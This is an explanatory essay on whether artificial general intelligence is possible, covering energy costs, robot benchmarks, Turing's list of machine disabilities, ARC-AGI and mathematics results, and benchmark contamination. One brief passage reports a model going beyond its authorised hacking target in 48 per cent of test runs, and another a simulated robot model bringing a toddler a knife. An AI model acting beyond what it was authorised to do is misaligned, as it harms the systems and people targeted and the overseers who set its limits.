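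Topper found another version of the argument in Dreyfus. Planets follow their orbits without calculating them, and a soap bubble takes the shape with the smallest surface without solving an equation. Perhaps a brain likewise produces intelligent behaviour without computing it, in which case nobody knows how much work a computer would have to do to get the same result. The argument shows that a brain's efficiency doesn't prove that a computer can be efficient, but it doesn't show that a computer has to work harder than nature. Astronomers, for example, can calculate the planets' positions for the next thousand years in much less than a thousand years. Topper later decided that the argument fails.

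### The energy bill

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Chirimuuta quotes a comparison with a large computing cluster that draws 2 megawatts, about 100,000 times as much. But a cluster can serve many people at once, so it would be fairer to compare the energy each uses on a single task.

In August 2025 Google published a measurement of this kind. The median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. That is 864 joules, and a brain uses as much in

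864 J ÷ 20 W ≈ 43 seconds.

Someone who spends ten minutes writing a reply uses about 12,000 joules in the brain alone, so the machine may well use less energy than the person for this task. However, the figure for the machine is Google's own, and it is a median, which is a poor guide to the hardest requests. A program that works on a problem for hours uses far more energy.

Brains use far less energy to learn than large language models do. Over 30 years, a brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours. Meta reported that training the largest version of its Llama 3.1 language model took 30.84 million hours of processing on chips rated at 700 watts each. At full power, that comes to about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, or 4,000 times as much. However, a trained model can be copied without repeating the training, whereas every child has to learn from the start.

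A high cost does not make something impossible. If a machine needed 2 megawatts to do one person's work, then at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost 200 dollars an hour. That is too much to pay for washing dishes, but less than some lawyers charge. Chirimuuta says that nobody has yet made the estimates needed to tell whether the energy actually required is more than today's supply or more than the world could ever provide.

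The physical limit on energy efficiency is also the same for living things and machines. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, whatever the machine is made of. Suppose a computer does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the middle of Carlsmith's range for a brain, and erases 100 bits in each operation. It would need at least 0.0003 watts. Today's computers use far more energy than this minimum, but the minimum is well below the brain's 20 watts.

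### Easy for people, hard for machines

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because they evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and we are not very good at it. We therefore often struggle to explain how we do the things we find easiest.

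Robots now learn most of their skills, and how well they performed in 2025 and 2026 depended heavily on how familiar the work was. In a ten-month pilot at BMW's South Carolina plant in 2025, a humanoid robot from the company Figure worked at a fixed station behind safety barriers and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Epoch AI reports that the large majority of industrial robots follow scripts or a human operator, so they have even less to decide.

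Homes are harder for robots. Figure announced in September 2026 that robots running its neural network Helix 2.5 had tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never been in. They completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials. The robots had practised these tasks elsewhere, but Figure didn't adjust them to the new homes. A version of the network that hadn't first been trained on recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 9 per cent of trials. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that these are the company's own results and that independent experts have not reviewed them.

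If the robotics company Figure's results are right, they count against the claim that tacit knowledge can't get into a machine. Figure says it kept the task-specific training and other conditions the same, so the improvement came from data about what people do, without anyone having written down the rules for making a bed.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a much lower figure, saying that robots succeed in only 12 per cent of real household tasks, but this figure seems to come from simulated robots in simulated homes. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces it to a benchmark called BEHAVIOR-1K, on which the best team fully completed 12.4 per cent of tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Experts Establish the “North Star” for Domestic Robotics Field* explains that the V in BEHAVIOR stands for "virtual".

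Other tests compare the same program on easier and harder work. *LocoManiLab* (2026) tested twelve control programs for humanoid robots on tasks from their training and on new tasks, and XR-1 did best on the new tasks. *X2Real* (2026) tested programs for handling objects on a table in simulation, including its developers' own wall-oss-preview, and then tested them under unfamiliar conditions. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) gave the program π<sub>0.5</sub> five attempts at each task on a real robot.

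| Program | Easier work | Success | Harder work | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XR-1 | Tasks seen in training | 80.2% | New tasks | 25.2% |
| wall-oss-preview | Familiar conditions | 53.9% | Unfamiliar conditions | 34.3% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | Moving a named object | 95% | Choosing the object from a description | 0% |

The last row is the most revealing. π<sub>0.5</sub> put an aubergine on a plate in four attempts out of five, but failed every time it had to pick out the ingredient for ratatouille. It could handle the object but lacked the general knowledge to choose it. Pigey, the system that the paper proposes, succeeded in all 20 attempts at tasks of this kind. If its true success rate with these few objects were under 86 per cent, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be below 5 per cent. So common sense, the first of Denning's five areas, was missing from one program and present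 in another, at least to this small extent.

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) found a more basic gap when it tested several leading programs on tasks they had not trained on. No program had a success rate above 30 per cent on any task. Success fell below 20 per cent when something covered or hid the object, and to zero when the object was inside a container. None could keep track of an object that had gone out of sight, which babies learn to do in their first year or so. The paper attributes this last failure to the programs' inability to use what they had seen earlier. This is a design fault, and engineers know other ways to give a program a memory.

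General-purpose AI models have begun to control robots as well. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 76 of 182 tasks that involved handling objects, and Anthropic's Fable completed 45, with nine missing results counted as failures. None of the models got a robot to sit down properly, although Astra got within 20 centimetres of the target and made a sitting movement in five attempts, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so in seven out of eight.

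*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, first in writing and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always acted safely in writing, but with the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers chose situations likely to expose such failures, so the rate is little guide to how often they would happen in ordinary use. But Dreyfus would have recognised the pattern, in which a system can state the right rule and still fail to see that it applies to the situation in front of it.

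None of these tests alone can show whether a failure comes from the robot's body or from the program controlling it. One way to find out is to let a person take over. The company 1X, which makes a home robot called NEO, lets owners book a remote expert to supervise chores that the robot can't yet do alone. If an expert can do a chore by steering the robot's motors and seeing only through its cameras, the chore doesn't require living hands, and the robot needs better control. If the expert fails too, the robot may need better fingers or a sense of touch.

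## What do the successes and failures of AI systems show?

One success refutes the claim that no machine can do a certain task, whereas a failure counts only against the machine tested and perhaps others like it. Suppose a robot fails 100 separate attempts to thread a needle. If it could succeed 3 per cent of the time, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 per cent. We can therefore be fairly sure that this robot is bad at threading needles, but we have learned very little about what other robots can do.

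Successes can also mislead, because the machine may have seen the answers beforehand or done an easier task than the one in dispute. A failure may exaggerate a machine's limits if the test takes away something the machine has in normal use.

### Turing's list of disabilities

In 1950, people often granted that machines might do many clever things but insisted that some particular ability would always be beyond them. Turing listed sixteen examples and noted that people usually gave no reasons for these claims. He suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different. He compared this reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

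| A machine would never … | What machines do by late 2026 | Is the claim refuted? |
|---|---|---|
| Make mistakes | Chatbots often state falsehoods | Yes |
| Learn from experience | A draughts program improved by playing in the 1950s | Yes |
| Use words properly | Chatbots write fluent and fitting answers | Yes, as a matter of performance |
| Make someone fall in love with it | Some users say they love their chatbots | Yes |
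| Be beautiful | Many people admire Concorde | Yes |
| Be the subject of its own thought | Some programs test and rewrite their own code | Yes, in Turing's modest sense |
| Do something really new | Programs have helped to prove new theorems | Yes, if the proofs are right |
| Have a sense of humour | Chatbots write jokes that people find funny | For writing jokes |
| Be kind; be friendly | Chatbots give answers that readers find caring | For behaviour |
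| Tell right from wrong | Language models usually do so in writing, but less reliably when they control a robot | Partly |
| Have initiative | Some AI agents go beyond their instructions | Partly |
| Be resourceful | AI agents repair faulty software but give up good research ideas too soon | Partly |
| Have as much diversity of behaviour as a person | No single machine does | No |
| Fall in love; enjoy strawberries and cream | Nobody knows how to test this | Nobody can tell |

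The claim that machines cannot make mistakes puzzled Turing. He thought critics might mean that a machine could be identified in conversation because it was too good at arithmetic, and he replied that its programmer could have it make errors on purpose. He also saw no reason why a machine with no mechanical fault could not reach false conclusions, and language models now do so without being programmed to.

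There is some experimental evidence on humour and kindness. In 2024 the psychologists Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz had people rate jokes without knowing who wrote them, and they rated ChatGPT's jokes at least as highly as those by ordinary people. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues showed health professionals answers from doctors and from ChatGPT to 195 patients' questions. The professionals preferred ChatGPT's answer in nearly 79 per cent of comparisons and rated its answers as more empathetic. Neither experiment shows that ChatGPT was amused or cared about anyone.

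AI has shown initiative, but in an unwelcome form. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time in a test of hacking tasks when run without OpenAI's usual safeguards.

Turing thought the complaint that machines lack diversity of behaviour was really about their limited storage, since until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits were very rare. Storage has since grown more than a billionfold, and machines behave in far more varied ways. But a machine whose behaviour was as diverse as a person's would be close to AGI, so this item can't be settled before the main question is.

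The claim that machines do nothing new goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, because he hadn't worked out the consequences of his own instructions. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially likely to assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. The theorems mathematicians prove about whole numbers follow from axioms they already accept, but finding a proof can take centuries.

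Turing also noticed that people stop being impressed once they learn how a machine does something, because any method it uses has to be mechanical. That reaction makes the list harder to refute, but it turns a claim about what machines can do into one about how they do it.

### Puzzles designed to resist AI

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that people can solve without special knowledge. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. A harder set followed in March 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best AI score on it that May was 3.0 per cent, and treats scores below 5 per cent as probably noise. GPT-6 Astra had scored 95.0 per cent by September 2026,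 according to OpenAI's own table.

Some of that rise may come from practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs these tests, had already argued that the leading models had trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the foundation's own colour codes in its working, 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although its instructions had not mentioned them. A developer can also have a model invent new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful working. After millions of such puzzles, few in the real test would be unfamiliar. The score of 95 per cent still refutes the claim that no machine could solve puzzles of this kind, but it is weaker evidence that the machine can handle other kinds of new problem.

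The foundation designed its third test, ARC-AGI-3, to make such practice less useful. It has 135 small games, of which 110 are unpublished and differ in kind from the public ones. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can take a handful of actions, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine lessons from earlier ones.

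A machine gets credit for learning quickly. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, its score for the level is

*S* = (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>,

with a limit on the extra credit for beating the baseline. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. At the launch in March 2026, the best score was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table sets the early scores beside those of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

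| Test | Best early score | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, on a corrected set |

The foundation says that people can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, so a typical person may not be able to solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the unpublished ones. A machine can therefore score well below 100 per cent and still do better than most people.

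### When a low score is the test's fault

The harness in the table is the software that connects a model to the game. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it also dropped the oldest moves when the record of play grew long. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the model could keep its reasoning and summarise old moves.

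ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar jump on unpublished games. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's memory features. With the second harness, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The baseline is the median for people who completed the level, so it excludes those who got stuck.

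TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two models had used different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent. The higher figure is still relevant to what machines can do, because the human testers could remember their own plans without anyone considering it cheating.

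Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people may one day date the creation of AGI to about the time of this model. It also reports independent researchers' warnings that the record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. OpenAI says the settings it changed don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize describes them as general ways of managing memory. But ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Most work outside a game lacks the fixed rules and definite goals that these games have.

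The foundation had expected machines to need many more actions than people even in the games they could finish. It now finds that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. However, Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while a human tester earned about $13 for each game attempted, plus a small bonus for finishing.

### New mathematics

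FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. The best program solved about 5 per cent of them in July 2025. Astra later scored 97.6 per cent, but the two results aren't strictly comparable because Epoch AI had corrected errors in the set. Corrections alone could explain the rise only if nearly all the original problems had been faulty. Scores also rose on the corrected set, where GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier scored 83.0 per cent.

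These problems have known answers, which could leak. An open problem has no answer to leak, so solving one is better evidence of new work. OpenAI published two results on prime numbers along with Astra. The first is about how close together primes can be. If *p*<sub>*n*</sub> is the *n*th prime, mathematicians had known for more than a decade that

*p*<sub>*n*+1</sub> − *p*<sub>*n*</sub> ≤ 246

for infinitely many *n*. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced 246 to 240, and OpenAI says that Astra helped to reduce it to 186. The still unproved twin prime conjecture is that 2 would do. The second result is about unusually large gaps, and improves part of a formula that had stood for more than 80 years.

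OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had tried to prove since the 1970s. The conjecture is that if closing any single road in a network would never cut one town off from another, there is always a list of loops that never repeat a road within a loop and that, in total, use every road exactly twice.

A proof is easier to trust than most machine output because people can check it without knowing how the machine found it. OpenAI has released the proofs of its two prime-gap results, along with part of Astra's working and material for verifying them. But all three claims come from the company that sells the models, so confirmation by outside mathematicians matters. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied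 that the model had only found solutions that were already published.

If even one of the new proofs is right and its main idea came from a machine, then machines can find new mathematics. That wouldn't show how often they succeed, because a company can announce its successes and leave out its failures. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularized the term AGI, told Musser that Astra was faster than he was but had done nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is one user's impression, but it is consistent with a system that can extend existing mathematics and seldom starts a new line of thought.

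### Can the scores be trusted?

The strongest evidence against taking scores at face value comes from programming. SWE-bench contains 2,294 problems from real software projects, in which a program has to change the code so that it passes the project's own tests. Leading models scored about 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked. Landgrebe and Smith report that OpenAI stopped using this subset in February 2026 after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had often failed. OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

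Tests that reject correct code lower a model's score, and leaked solutions raise it. The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that OpenAI picked because a model had trouble with them. If the 82 were the only flawed problems, a program that failed them all and solved everything else would score 83.6 per cent. Scores of about 80 per cent may therefore have been close to the highest possible without remembering leaked solutions, or they may owe a lot to memory, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

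SWE-bench Pro tests AI systems on code that was not publicly available, and leading models scored about 23 per cent when it came out. Landgrebe and Smith contrast this with scores above 70 per cent on the older test, though they acknowledge that the new problems are also longer and harder.

Leaks also affect tests of knowledge. In one experiment, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and asked models to fill it in. Some commercial models could, which is hard to explain unless they had already seen the questions, because each question has many possible wrong answers.

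Companies can also raise a score by choosing what to publish. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Landgrebe and Smith cite evidence that some companies privately tried many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Suppose a company tries 20 equally good versions, and luck typically moves a rating by 10 points up or down. The highest of the 20 ratings will on average be about 19 points too high.

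Landgrebe and Smith see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They accept that flawed tests don't prove AGI impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith think machines can't cope with material unlike what they trained on, so they expect machines to fail if testers keep writing new problems and withhold them from training. Success on such problems could count against their view. The unpublished games of ARC-AGI-3 are a fairly good test of this, and Astra did well. The test isn't decisive, because Astra might have practised on similar games, and the games are much tidier than the changing world Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

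### Research without an answer key

Open-ended work is harder to score, because no one can write down the right answer in advance. One solution is to send papers by AI systems to academic conferences without telling the reviewers who wrote them. In 2025 reviewers for a workshop scored one of three papers by The AI Scientist-v2 above the threshold for acceptance. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that such results prove little. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, so luck can help anyone who submits often. If a weak paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, someone who submits 20 of them has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

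Kirgis and colleagues instead gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to an AI agent, a program that can plan and act over many steps. The papers' authors then judged its work. One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of access to the model, powerful chips for experiments and the open web.

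The authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Both authors found the choice of experiments poorly justified and the writing hard to follow. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. One author called this conclusion "a huge leap".

Lack of time or money does not explain the papers' faults. In the first project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after about five, and it finished with most of its budget unspent. It had AI reviewers, including a copy of itself that saw only the finished paper, and its own reviewer never recommended acceptance. These reviewers found many of the faults that human experts later found, but the agent mostly added qualifications when it needed to rethink the experiments. Both papers also exceeded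 the page limit.

The agent did much better at the engineering. It surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faults in rented computers and produced complete papers with little help from people. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix, which was too pessimistic. They were somewhat too hopeful about the research, with a median estimate of 30 per cent for the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

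Two papers are a small sample, and the judges knew that a machine had written them. They had also already answered the questions in their own way. Still, a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced nearly all the same faults. Many human papers fail at conferences like this too, and most people couldn't write one. The result therefore shows that these systems fell short of good researchers, which matters for AGI because research is something people do. It gives no reason why a better system must fail in the same way. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could help train such a system if they can tell good research from bad, but two papers, both bad, are not yet enough to show whether they can.

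### A long afternoon at the computer

AI systems show a similar pattern in office work. The 108 tasks in XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take people a median of about 1.6 hours each. In one, the agent has to claim back expenses. To do this, it must read a guide, find the right amount among messy receipts, look up the order in an email account and a bank account, and notice a new email that changes the task. It must also ask the user about an inconsistency that the documents can't resolve.

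The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks but earned 54.8 per cent of the available points. On the original OSWorld test, whose tasks take people about two minutes, the same model scored 83.5 per cent. It seldom had trouble with buttons or menus. Agents forgot conditions, missed messages that arrived halfway through a task, guessed when they should have asked and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on finding and correcting their own errors.

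OpenAI reports 72.6 per cent for Astra, but this is a score for points earned on an offline version of the test. The closest comparison is with the 54.8 per cent, though it is inexact because the tasks differ. A company processing expenses cares about completed claims, because a form with one wrong total may be as useless as a blank one.

### Do the doubts concern language models or all machines?

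Many prominent critics of today's AI expect other machines to succeed where language models fail. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that a language model's errors build up as it writes. If each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, the chance that an answer of *n* words stays on course is

P = (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each word has an independent chance *e* = 0.001 of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 words has a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors, and one of 5,000 words has a chance of less than 1 per cent.

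The weak assumption is that errors are independent and permanent. The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 have about 27 checkpoints on average. If the best agent had passed each one independently with a probability of 54.8 per cent, it would have completed about one task in 11 million, but it completed one in five. Its failures were concentrated in some tasks and absent from others. LeCun is right that long tasks are a problem, since *OSWorld 2.0* found that the completion rate fell almost to zero on the longest ones. But a model that noticed its mistakes could correct them. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed a design for machines that learn how the world works and use that knowledge to predict what their actions will do.

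In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described a simple network that learned to copy binary numbers from examples that were all even, and so ended in 0. Given the odd number 1111, it answered 1110. A person who saw the same examples would probably guess that the rule was to copy the number. The network treated each digit separately, and none of its examples had a 1 in the last place. Marcus concludes that networks need help from explicit symbols and rules, and he recommends building systems that combine the two. A network that handles every digit with the same weights also avoids this error, so the experiment shows a bad inductive bias in one design.

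The same distinction applies to surveys of experts. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report for which it had surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who answered the question, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about one way of building AGI, so the result doesn't show that most experts think AGI is impossible, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. The survey also came before the results of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

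In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts a question that bears more directly on whether AGI is possible: how likely is it that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists? The median answer was 80 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent includes the chance that AGI is impossible, but also the chances that it arrives after 2100, that a catastrophe or ban stops the work, and that the panel can't agree on whether a system is AGI. Someone who gives the median answer, and trusts the panel to recognise AGI correctly, can therefore put the chance that AGI is impossible at no more than 20 per cent.
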